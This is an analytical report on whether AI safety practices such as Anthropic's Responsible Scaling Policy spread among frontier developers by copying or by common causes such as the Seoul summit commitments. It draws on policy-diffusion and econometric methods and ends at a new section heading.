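# How safety practices spread among AI developers, and whether nearby rivals create pressure to match them

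## What does it mean for a safety practice to spread by proximity?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, built by its Google DeepMind laboratory), Meta, and xAI (Grok). DeepSeek is one of several in China. No single regulator sets safety rules for all of them, so much of what they do about safety began as company policy. When one company announces a new safety practice, another sometimes announces something similar soon after. The second company may have learned from the first or felt pressure to keep up with it. Or both may have reacted to the same news or law, in which case the second would have acted anyway.

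One such practice is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company should add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief would need to run a copy). Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. The policy's first version, from September 2023, defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank.

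A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Misuse safeguards are technical measures to stop users with bad intentions from getting the help they want. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards rely on classifiers, automated filters that check both what users send and what the model sends back. They mainly target people with fairly modest means and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. Outside evaluation is when people from other organisations test a developer's models or check the developer's reasoning. It ranges from a round of tests before a launch to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to internal systems and staff.

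Some of these practices are much more visible than others. A competitor can read a framework or a system card the day it is published, but can't easily tell how well a classifier works or what an outside evaluator was allowed to see. Counting published documents will therefore tend to overstate how far the work behind them has spread.

### Diffusion and its mechanisms

A practice spreads by diffusion when one adopter's choice changes the chance that another will adopt it. Some social scientists use a looser definition. *The Dimensions of Diffusion*, by Givan, Roberts and Soule, takes one from the sociologist Everett Rogers that covers any innovation spreading through direct or indirect channels across a social system. Political scientists emphasise influence. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) say that a policy diffuses when one country, state or city's policies influence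 another's.

Under the strict definition, diffusion from developer A to developer B is the difference between two probabilities. The first is the probability that B adopts a safeguard this year, given that A already has. The second is the probability that B would have adopted it if A had not, under the same laws, with the same scandals in the news and the same customers. Nobody observes the second probability, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from having to estimate it.

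Gilardi (2016) separates diffusion from convergence, which is the degree to which policies become more alike. Two developers that publish near-identical frameworks after the same government summit have converged, even if B paid no attention to A. Gilardi also notes that researchers can study the abandonment of a policy as diffusion, for example when B drops a commitment because A dropped it.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tested four explanations for why one government's choice might influence another's: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. It found evidence for all four in the spread of antismoking laws across the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

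A city learns when its officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it because it succeeded. Shipan and Volden had no direct measure of success at the city level, so they used the "opportunity to learn", meaning how broadly other cities in the same state had already adopted the policy. They justify this substitute by noting that cities rarely repealed these laws and that health research found them effective. They concede that without such evidence, it would be harder to say what cities had learned from each other.

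An AI developer can learn whether a rival's safeguards are affordable, but it has little evidence about whether they work. Anthropic reports that it put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It is much less clear whether they lower the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results.

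Economic competition affects adoption through financial gains and losses. A city that bans smoking in restaurants may fear losing diners to the next town, and this kind of negative spillover makes adoption less likely. A developer whose filter refuses legitimate biology questions may likewise fear losing paying researchers to a rival. Spillovers can also be positive, as when neighbouring governments gain from building infrastructure to a common standard. If large customers asked every AI supplier for the same safety documents, developers would similarly gain from using a common format.

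Imitation is copying in order to look like someone else. Shipan and Volden distinguish it from learning by its focus on the actor rather than the action. Their example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did. They tested whether cities followed their nearest larger neighbour and found that this effect faded sooner than the others. Larger cities imitated less and learned more. By analogy, smaller AI developers would probably imitate more than larger ones, though a sample of American cities is weak evidence for that.

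Coercion requires power over the adopter. The US federal government got states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. State governments can forbid cities to pass stricter laws of their own, and the tobacco industry encouraged them to do so. Shipan and Volden therefore expected coercion to *reduce* the number of city laws. Among AI developers, coercion should usually increase adoption. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act are beginning to require safety frameworks. If a developer adopts a framework after such a rule binds it, the adoption is only weak evidence that it copied another developer.

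In practice the mechanisms are hard to tell apart. When a neighbouring city restricts smoking in restaurants, officials next door get a chance to learn from it and an economic problem to consider at the same time. Shipan and Volden complain that earlier researchers often checked only whether a neighbour's adoption made a city more likely to adopt, although several mechanisms would produce that result. The same problem applies to AI. Evidence that developers follow those close to them would not show whether they do so because they have seen good results or because they want to look respectable.

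### Why organisations grow alike

Decades earlier, sociologists had a similar list. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, named three pressures that make organisations in the same line of business so alike: coercive pressure from political influence and the need for legitimacy, mimetic pressure from uncertainty, and normative pressure from the professions. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts one of the cases that shaped the idea. WNET, a public television station in New York, faced deep cuts in its government funding and had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster. Harrison also notes that companies' structures start to look the same as employees move between them, which matters for AI.

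The two lists overlap only partly. Coercion appears in both, although DiMaggio and Powell include any dependence on another organisation, such as a main funder, while Shipan and Volden look mostly at higher levels of government. Imitation corresponds to mimetic pressure. Normative pressure isn't one of Shipan and Volden's mechanisms. The closest match is what Gilardi and Wasserfallen call emulation, in which policymakers respond to how appropriate a policy seems. None of the three pressures corresponds to learning or economic competition, because DiMaggio and Powell wanted to explain similarity that doesn't necessarily make organisations more efficient.

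In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture given forty years later, Powell (2023) reduced the argument to a set of conditions. Fierce competition that selects strongly on performance is enough to make organisations alike. Without such competition, organisations may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one other condition holds: they are subject to common regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or professions actively shape the work.

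Frontier AI seems to fall on both sides of this divide. Developers compete fiercely on what their models can do, but the market only weakly rewards protection against rare disasters, because customers can hardly judge it and it is very hard to tell whether it works. DiMaggio and Powell proposed that the more uncertain the link between means and ends, the more an organisation will model itself on others it believes successful. They also proposed that organisations in a field become alike faster when they have few visible organisational models to choose from. If they are right, we should expect AI developers to copy a respected rival's safety framework quickly, and the speed of copying would be very weak evidence of the framework's quality.

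### Closeness and rivalry

Boschma (2005), in *La proximité et l’innovation*, distinguishes five kinds of proximity between firms: cognitive, organisational, social, institutional and geographical. On this view, firms an ocean apart may learn a great deal from each other while firms in the same city learn nothing, though a shared location can strengthen the other kinds of proximity. Boschma also warns that too much proximity can lock firms into what they already do.

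For frontier developers three kinds are worth separating:

- **Geographic proximity** is closeness through location. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.
- **Institutional proximity** is closeness through shared bodies and partners. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safety.
- **Personnel proximity** is closeness through people who move between firms or know each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and several of his co-founders came from OpenAI.

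OpenAI and Anthropic fall under all three headings, so if one adopts a practice after the other, that alone can't show which tie mattered, or whether any did.

Rivalry is distinct from proximity, although some sociologists treat it as a form of proximity. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, observes that researchers have variously proposed contact, communication and competition to explain why one person's adoption of an innovation affects another's view of it. Separating competition from proximity is useful for AI because a developer in China can take customers from one in California even if they share no neighbourhood, industry body or former staff. Organisations can also be close without competing, as with a company and the university laboratory that trains its researchers.

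Closeness and rivalry would also produce different orders of adoption. If safety practices spread through closeness, developers near the first mover should adopt before distant ones that compete with it just as hard. If rivalry drives the spread, the first mover's most direct competitors should adopt next, wherever they are located.

### Promise, rule and practice

"Adopting" a safety practice can mean at least three things. A developer can make a public promise about what it intends to do. It can write a rule telling its staff what they must do and when. Or it can have a working practice, which is what its staff and systems do from day to day.

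Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy has examples of promises, rules and practices. The promises are goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as ambitious research into information security, which the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The rule is that outside experts must review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. When Anthropic announced the revision in February 2026, none of its models yet triggered this requirement, and the company was running pilots. The practice is the use of level 3 classifiers, which had been filtering traffic since 2025.

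The gap between these levels is called decoupling, which means displaying a policy to outsiders while practice differs from it. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations*, which treated formal structure as myth and ceremony. DiMaggio and Powell argue that as an innovation spreads, it passes a threshold beyond which adopting it brings legitimacy but no longer improves performance. A late adopter's framework might then deserve more suspicion than an early adopter's, although the late adopter may also have had better models to copy.

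How deeply a developer adopts a practice probably also affects how much proximity matters. Companies knew about business computers long before they had the technical knowledge to use them well, which they got from consultants and service firms. Safety practices may well spread the same way. A developer can read a published framework and write a similar promise without any close tie to the company that published it. But running a classifier that stops weapons requests without blocking ordinary chemistry takes know-how that developers mostly don't publish, so a shared partner or a new hire from the first developer to run one could help a lot. A study that counts only published promises could therefore miss a real effect of proximity.

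### The race to the top

Anthropic describes a "race to the top" as a situation in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their models' safeguards, the converse of a race to the bottom. From the start, its policy reflected the hope that announcing it would encourage other AI companies to introduce similar frameworks, and that these would over time become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. Legislation matters because it can extend a practice to every developer under the legislature's authority, including those that would never have adopted it voluntarily.

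In 2026, Anthropic judged that this part of the plan had largely worked. It says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies have added classifiers against biological weapons much like its own. Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion, and its evidence is a sequence of events. That sequence is equally consistent with a race to the top and with several companies responding to the same public alarm about AI in 2023, one of them slightly sooner than the rest.

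Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would lead other companies and governments to act together. It acknowledges that this mostly didn't happen, partly because its own tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. It also expects that a company acting alone will find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic's revised policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

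Pressure to match rivals can weaken safety practices as well as strengthen them. In Shipan and Volden's textbook case, American states that fear attracting poor people from their neighbours have a reason to cut welfare benefits below what they would otherwise choose. A developer that watches its rivals closely enough to copy an improved safeguard will notice just as quickly when one of them drops a costly one, and it can copy that too.

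## Which safety practices have spread among AI developers, and how fast?

Safety frameworks have the clearest record of any safety practice because each is a dated public document. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. Eleven other developers have since published their own, the earliest three months later and most more than sixteen months later.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates every public version of these documents. The table gives Zhu's date for each developer's first version and its lag behind Anthropic's. The last column, a rough measure of content, shows how many of nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, each framework contained in December 2025. These counts come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own.

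| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic | METR's elements present (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 7.9 | 9 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 8.9 | 5 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 9.4 | 7 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16.5 | 9 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 16.6 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 16.6 | 9 |
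| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 16.7 | 8 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | 16.7 | 6 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 16.7 | 4 |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 16.9 | 5 |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, Magic is a start-up that builds coding models, and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips.

Companies have published their first safety frameworks in clusters. None did so between early July 2024 and early February 2025, and then seven did within fifteen days. The total then stopped rising. METR counted twelve in both March and December 2025, and Zhu, whose coding rules date from September 2026, also counts twelve.

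Two of the dates make adoption look faster than it was, because they refer to preliminary versions. OpenAI labelled its first version a beta and replaced it in April 2025. xAI's first version was a draft, and the company didn't issue a finished one until August 2025, 23 months after Anthropic did.

### Who asked for frameworks in 2023

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy first, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting the idea and says it introduced the concept in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which explains the concept, came out a week after Anthropic's policy. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties, and it credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on the framing.

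METR's design has the same if-then structure as Anthropic's policy. It also calls for tests that give early warning, readiness to pause if a model passes a limit before the protections are in place, and ways for staff and outsiders to check that the company is following the policy. METR supplied sample wording for each part, so two companies' frameworks may be similar because both drew on METR, even if neither copied the other.

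METR thought it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its framework twelve weeks later. METR didn't say whom it had consulted, but a footnote cited public statements about responsible scaling by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary. At least one government was therefore discussing the idea in the same month that Anthropic published its policy.

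The UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a speech beforehand, Donelan invited developers to put forward their plans for "responsible capability scaling", TechInformed reported. The government also wrote to companies directly, in September according to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas, starting with capability scaling. The others include the security of model weights, outside reports of vulnerabilities and ways to identify AI-generated material.

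The UK government's definition of capability scaling is close to that of a safety framework. A company would say in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published replies on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's list also includes Inflection, a smaller American developer.

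Within six weeks of Anthropic's framework, six leading developers had each published a safety policy in answer to the same questions from a minister. These replies were much less substantial than frameworks, so they are weak evidence of fast diffusion. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon replied in October 2023 but took another fifteen months to publish frameworks. In *AI safety policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the replies with the 42 practices that the government had suggested and concluded that the leading companies were not meeting them.

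In an update for the summit dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) described work on a "Preparedness Framework". In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI assigned the new team behind the framework to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests of dangerous capabilities, protective actions and oversight.

OpenAI's framework followed in December, with the same basic logic as Anthropic's but a different structure. Anthropic gives each model a single overall level. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that these levels loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI scored each category of risk separately as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below,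 and would stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below critical.

### Did Anthropic's policy cause the early followers?

Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months", which is a better description of OpenAI, which took three months, than of Google DeepMind, which took eight. There is some direct evidence that both companies had Anthropic in mind. In its first framework, OpenAI credited other organisations with "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Staff at Google DeepMind (2024) described their framework as broadly similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

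OpenAI's acknowledgement shows that it knew about Anthropic's earlier policy. But in the same passage, OpenAI presented its framework as one more way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published. OpenAI also had a request from the British government to answer. Anthropic's policy may well have led OpenAI to act sooner or influenced what it wrote, but OpenAI might have produced a framework without it.

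The timing of Meta's framework is harder to reconcile with a race to the top. Anthropic's policy was public from the first day, and Meta had answered the UK's questions in October 2023, yet Meta took sixteen and a half months to publish a framework. Six other companies published theirs within the next two weeks. If competition with Anthropic put pressure on Meta, that pressure was weak for more than a year. The cluster of publications suggests that a deadline had more influence.

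### The Seoul commitments

The deadline came from the next summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and the UK government published the text on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI; France's Mistral AI; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East; and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu from Asia.

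Each company promised to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Companies that already had a framework had met this part of the pledge, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

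Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published only four days before it, so Anthropic's framework probably had little effect on when Google DeepMind published, though it may have influenced the content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents all twelve frameworks as coming after the summit. Zhu does too, but Zhu's dates put these three before it. METR also counted the three as earlier in the first edition of its survey, in August 2024.

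The Seoul summit changed little for the early adopters. OpenAI said at the time that the commitments aligned with steps it had already taken. The other companies publicly promised to adopt, by a set deadline, what had been a practice of only three companies. Naver published four weeks after the summit and Magic after six. The February 2025 group waited until the deadline was close or just past.

Anthropic's policy may also have influenced later companies indirectly, by helping to shape what governments asked for at Seoul. Governments then got those companies to act. In that case, Anthropic would have contributed to Meta's framework even if Meta felt no competitive pressure to match it. METR could claim the same kind of influence, though, since it had hoped from the start that company policies would inform standards and regulation.

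Four more companies signed the promise after the summit, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of the twenty have published frameworks. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of these eight caught up in the ten months after the deadline. DeepSeek appears on neither of METR's lists.

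### What the frameworks have in common

By December 2025, all twelve frameworks included some safeguards on deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the document. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and nine specified when or how often the company would test its models. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven committed the company to full capability elicitation, which means trying hard to draw out everything a model can do so that the tests don't underestimate it.

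The elements found in every framework are mostly ones that a company can promise in general terms, such as a plan to update the document, which requires little work. Halting development could be very expensive, and a third of the frameworks set no condition for doing so. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so its totals count firm and vague commitments equally.

The dangers that the frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Their biological thresholds are very similar. Anthropic's applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. OpenAI's applies to meaningful help for "novice" actors with basic relevant training. G42's refers to someone with only introductory experience in biology, and one of Microsoft's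 refers to a "medium-skilled actor" with a science or engineering education.

OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. In a borderline case, these different baselines could lead two companies to different answers about equally capable models.

Some of the documents differ more. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outcomes, but sets no threshold for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions. xAI and Magic rely much more than the others on numerical benchmarks. In December 2025, for example, xAI's condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK.

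The element counts only weakly support the idea that late adopters' frameworks deserve more suspicion. The first three frameworks contain all nine elements, and the later nine average about seven. But Meta, G42 and Microsoft, all from the February 2025 group, also have all nine, while Naver, which published eight months earlier, has five. The counts come from the versions in force in December 2025. The three early adopters had each revised their frameworks at least once by then, so they had more chances to improve them.

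### Stronger safeguards against biological misuse

The biological safeguards of 2025 are a better test of whether developers adopt each other's safety practices as well as their written policies. Anthropic had its level 3 safeguards working in May 2025, about twenty months after it wrote the rule requiring them. It took that long partly because the rule applied only once a model became capable enough.

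OpenAI took a comparable step in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. This gap is even shorter than the one between their frameworks, but it is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, published a month before Anthropic acted, already required strong safeguards before deploying a model with "High" biological capability. OpenAI had also found that its deep research models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies already had rules for such models, and their models approached the threshold at about the same time.

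xAI had a filter of its own by August 2025. Its framework of 20 August described topics that a biological-weapons filter should cover and named outside organisations that had helped to identify them. Two days later, Zhu found, xAI replaced the file under the same date and removed one name from that list, AISI, the abbreviation used by government AI safety institutes. The wording suggests that xAI drew on outside expertise to decide what its filter should block.

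The record is vague beyond these three. Anthropic credits other companies with similar classifiers but doesn't name them or give dates. All twelve frameworks mention deployment safeguards, which could range from training a model to refuse dangerous requests to running layers of filters, as Anthropic does.

Even with the know-how, a developer has to integrate a classifier into the systems that serve customers and keep it cheap enough to run on a huge volume of traffic. A company with weaker models may reasonably have put off that work in 2025, so the lack of a classifier doesn't always mean the company failed to adopt a safeguard it needed. For a fair comparison, we'd need to know when each developer's models first reached the level at which its own rules called for the safeguard.

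### Practices that stayed with one company or spread late

All twelve frameworks include a plan for updates, but only seven developers had issued a second labelled version when Zhu assembled the collection in 2026. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not. Anthropic had issued nine versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four.

Developers also differ in how they tell readers what has changed. The most informative method is a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. Anthropic began publishing redlines in May 2025 and is still the only developer that does. It has redlined five of the eight revisions listed in Zhu's appendix (Zhu gives the total as seven in the text). Since it started, the only revision it has not redlined is version 3.0, its largest.

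A weaker method, the itemised changelog, has spread further. The company chooses which individual changes to list and how to word them. Anthropic published one in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025, followed by Microsoft in February 2026 and Meta and Google DeepMind in April 2026. The last three came after California began requiring a published justification for material changes, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog, so the timing fits a response to regulation at least as well as it fits imitation. xAI has published no account of any of its revisions.

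Redlines haven't spread, even though any word processor can produce one and a rival needs no special knowledge or staff to copy the practice. Reluctance seems a more likely obstacle than difficulty. A redline shows the commitments a company has loosened as plainly as the ones it has added, and Zhu found that developers' own accounts were more likely to leave out the loosened ones. Companies close to the first adopter may be no more likely than others to take up a practice that exposes them in this way, even if it is easy to copy.

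Oversight roles inside companies have hardly spread either. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees compliance with the policy. More than two years later, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework, out of twelve, described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, and the other eight earned no credit on this point. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no part in checking the company's work. Stelling and colleagues estimate that a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score three times the current median, so most of the stronger commitments have not spread beyond the companies that first made them.

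Anthropic's Risk Reports are much newer. Under its revised policy of February 2026, the company must publish one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report assesses the overall risk from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company decided to go ahead with them.

Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way, and they hoped others would adopt Risk Reports. They last updated their analysis on 17 March 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Even OpenAI took three months to follow Anthropic with a framework in 2023, so their observation is a baseline for measuring how Risk Reports spread, not evidence that rivals have rejected them.

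Other developers may also be producing some of the same material without publishing it. Williams and Freund note that the contents of a Risk Report look broadly consistent with what companies must report to authorities under California's law and the EU's code of practice. A rival that already writes such reports for a regulator would have much less work before publishing one, though it would still have to decide to let its competitors and critics read it.

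## How can copying be told apart from a common cause?

OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and seven companies published theirs within fifteen days of each other in February 2025. Copying would explain both facts, but so would a common cause, meaning an outside event or shared trait that makes several firms act alike without copying one another. Economists and political scientists have worked for decades on how to tell the two apart, mostly by studying students, neighbourhoods and American states.

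### The reflection problem

This ambiguity is usually called the reflection problem, a name the economist Charles Manski gave it in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). It arises when a researcher sees how everyone in a population behaves and wants to know whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares this to watching a person and his mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew no optics couldn't tell, however often they watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

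For firms, the linear version of the problem looks like this:

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta\,\bar{y} + \eta\,z_i + \gamma\,\bar{z} + \delta\,s + u_i$$

Here $y_i$ is how far firm $i$ adopts a practice, and $\bar{y}$ is the average among its peers. The term $z_i$ represents the firm's own traits, such as how capable its models are, and $\bar{z}$ represents its peers' average traits. The term $s$ is a shock that affects the whole group, such as a government summit. The term $u_i$ covers everything else specific to the firm, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

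The coefficient $\beta$ is the peer effect, the change in one firm's behaviour caused by the behaviour of comparable firms, while $\gamma$ is the effect of those firms' characteristics. For example, $\gamma$ would capture a developer tightening its security because its rivals' models have become dangerous, regardless of what those rivals do about it.

The trouble is that the peer average comes from firms that follow the same equation. If we average both sides over a group large enough for the individual quirks to cancel, and solve for $\bar{y}$ (with $\beta$ below 1), we get:

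$$\bar{y} = \frac{\alpha + (\eta+\gamma)\,\bar{z} + \delta\,s}{1-\beta}$$

So the peers' average behaviour contains no information beyond their traits and the shock. Putting it back into the first equation gives:

$$y_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + \eta\,z_i + \frac{\gamma+\beta\eta}{1-\beta}\,\bar{z} + \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}\,s + u_i$$

At best, a researcher can estimate the four combined coefficients in this last equation. Four numbers aren't enough to recover five unknowns.

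In one hypothetical industry, firms copy each other ($\beta = 0.5$) but don't respond to their peers' traits ($\gamma = 0$), and $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\delta$ all equal 1. In a second, firms don't copy each other ($\beta = 0$) but do respond to their peers' traits ($\gamma = 1$), $\eta$ equals 1, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ equal 2. Firms in both industries then follow the same equation, $y_i = 2 + z_i + \bar{z} + 2s + u_i$, so no amount of data on their behaviour could tell the two industries apart. A simple correlation between firms and their peers is even less informative, because it would be positive in both industries and also in a third where firms responded only to the shock.

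The difference matters to anyone hoping to improve safety. If a campaigner persuades one firm to adopt a safeguard, the other firms will adopt it too in the first industry, but not in the second.

All of this assumes that the researcher knows who a firm's peers are. Manski's 1991 working paper shows that a researcher who doesn't already know this can't learn it from behaviour. In his example of school achievement, if the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit a theory in which students mirror their group and their own ability has no direct effect. The same data will fit a theory with no group influence if the researcher assumes that only ethnicity defines the group. Similarly, OpenAI's peers might be the companies in San Francisco, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum or everyone who signed at Seoul, and the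 publication dates can't show which group is the right one.

Manski lists two other sources of evidence: controlled experiments and people's own statements about why they act as they do. An experiment would require assigning AI developers to peer groups at random, which nobody is going to do. As for statements, OpenAI has credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, but companies have their own reasons to praise or ignore a rival.

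### Adding time

Researchers who study diffusion often use an event-history model. It follows every organisation that has not yet adopted, one period at a time, and estimates the chance that it adopts now. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used this approach in 1990 to study how American states adopted lotteries. A common form is:

$$\log\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = \lambda_t + \beta\,N_{i,t-1} + \eta\,z_{it}$$

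Here $h_{it}$ is the chance that developer $i$ adopts in month $t$, given that it hasn't already, and $N_{i,t-1}$ is the share of its neighbours that had adopted by the end of the previous month. Neighbours can be firms that are nearby, share staff or have any other tie the researcher chooses. The developer's own traits are represented by $z_{it}$, and the period effect $\lambda_t$ raises or lowers every developer's chance in that month. Using the logarithm of the odds on the left keeps the chance between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 2, for example, a developer with a 2% monthly chance when none of its neighbours has adopted would have a chance of about 13% once all of them have.

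Using the share of rivals that had adopted a practice by the previous month helps rule out influence in the other direction, since a choice made in March can't have caused one made in February. But the researcher has to get the delay right. A developer that publishes a framework in March after six months of drafting is responding to what its rivals had done by the previous autumn, and studies rarely have evidence for any particular delay. Rivals also announce their plans in advance, so a developer may respond before they act.

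The period effects account for summits and scandals, but they can also absorb the effect of copying. If every developer counts all the others as neighbours, the share of neighbours that have adopted in a given month is the same for every developer that hasn't yet adopted, so the model can't separate $\beta$ from $\lambda_t$. It can separate them only if developers have different neighbours, which is why proximity is useful to a researcher. Even then, an event that affects only one neighbourhood, such as a Californian bill that mostly worries Californian firms, could look like copying among them.

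The model also has to include companies that could have adopted a framework but didn't. Leaving out the eight Seoul signatories without one would make adoption look inevitable. It is harder to decide whether to include DeepSeek, which never signed, and the choice could change the estimate.

### Twelve developers that ignore each other

A common cause can easily be mistaken for copying, as a simple example shows. The numbers are invented, but the timing loosely follows the real record. Twelve developers each have a 2% chance of publishing a framework in any month. After eight months there is a summit, and the chance rises to 20% a month for nine more months. Each developer ignores the others throughout.

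The chance that a given developer still has no framework at the end is $0.98^8 \times 0.8^9$, or about 11.4%, so the expected number of adopters is $12 \times (1 - 0.114)$, or about 10.6.

| End of month | Each remaining developer's chance that month | Expected total of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 2% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 20% | 3.8 |
| 11 | 20% | 6.8 |
| 13 | 20% | 8.7 |
| 15 | 20% | 9.9 |
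| 17 | 20% | 10.6 |

The total rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as the developers without a framework run out. People associate this S-shaped curve with ideas catching on, and models of social learning can also produce it, so the curve's shape can't distinguish copying from a common cause. For example, *Essays in Dynamic Games* (Ishii, 2014) includes work with Mira Frick on how consumers adopt an innovation of uncertain quality when they can learn from each other, and S-shaped adoption is one of the resulting patterns.

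An event-history model without period effects would also mislead the researcher. The remaining developers adopt at 2% a month until about 15% of all developers have adopted, and at 20% a month after that. The researcher would conclude that early adopters had made the rest ten times as likely to follow. In this example, adding a variable for whether the summit has taken place would correct the mistake. With real companies, the researcher would need to know when the outside pressure rose and how strongly it affected each company.

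The real publication dates are more clustered than those in the illustration. Seven of the twelve companies published nothing between early July 2024 and early February 2025. If each had a 20% chance of publishing every month, the probability that all seven would publish nothing for seven months would be about 2 in 100,000. This counts against any steady process, including steady copying.

### Learning alone, learning together

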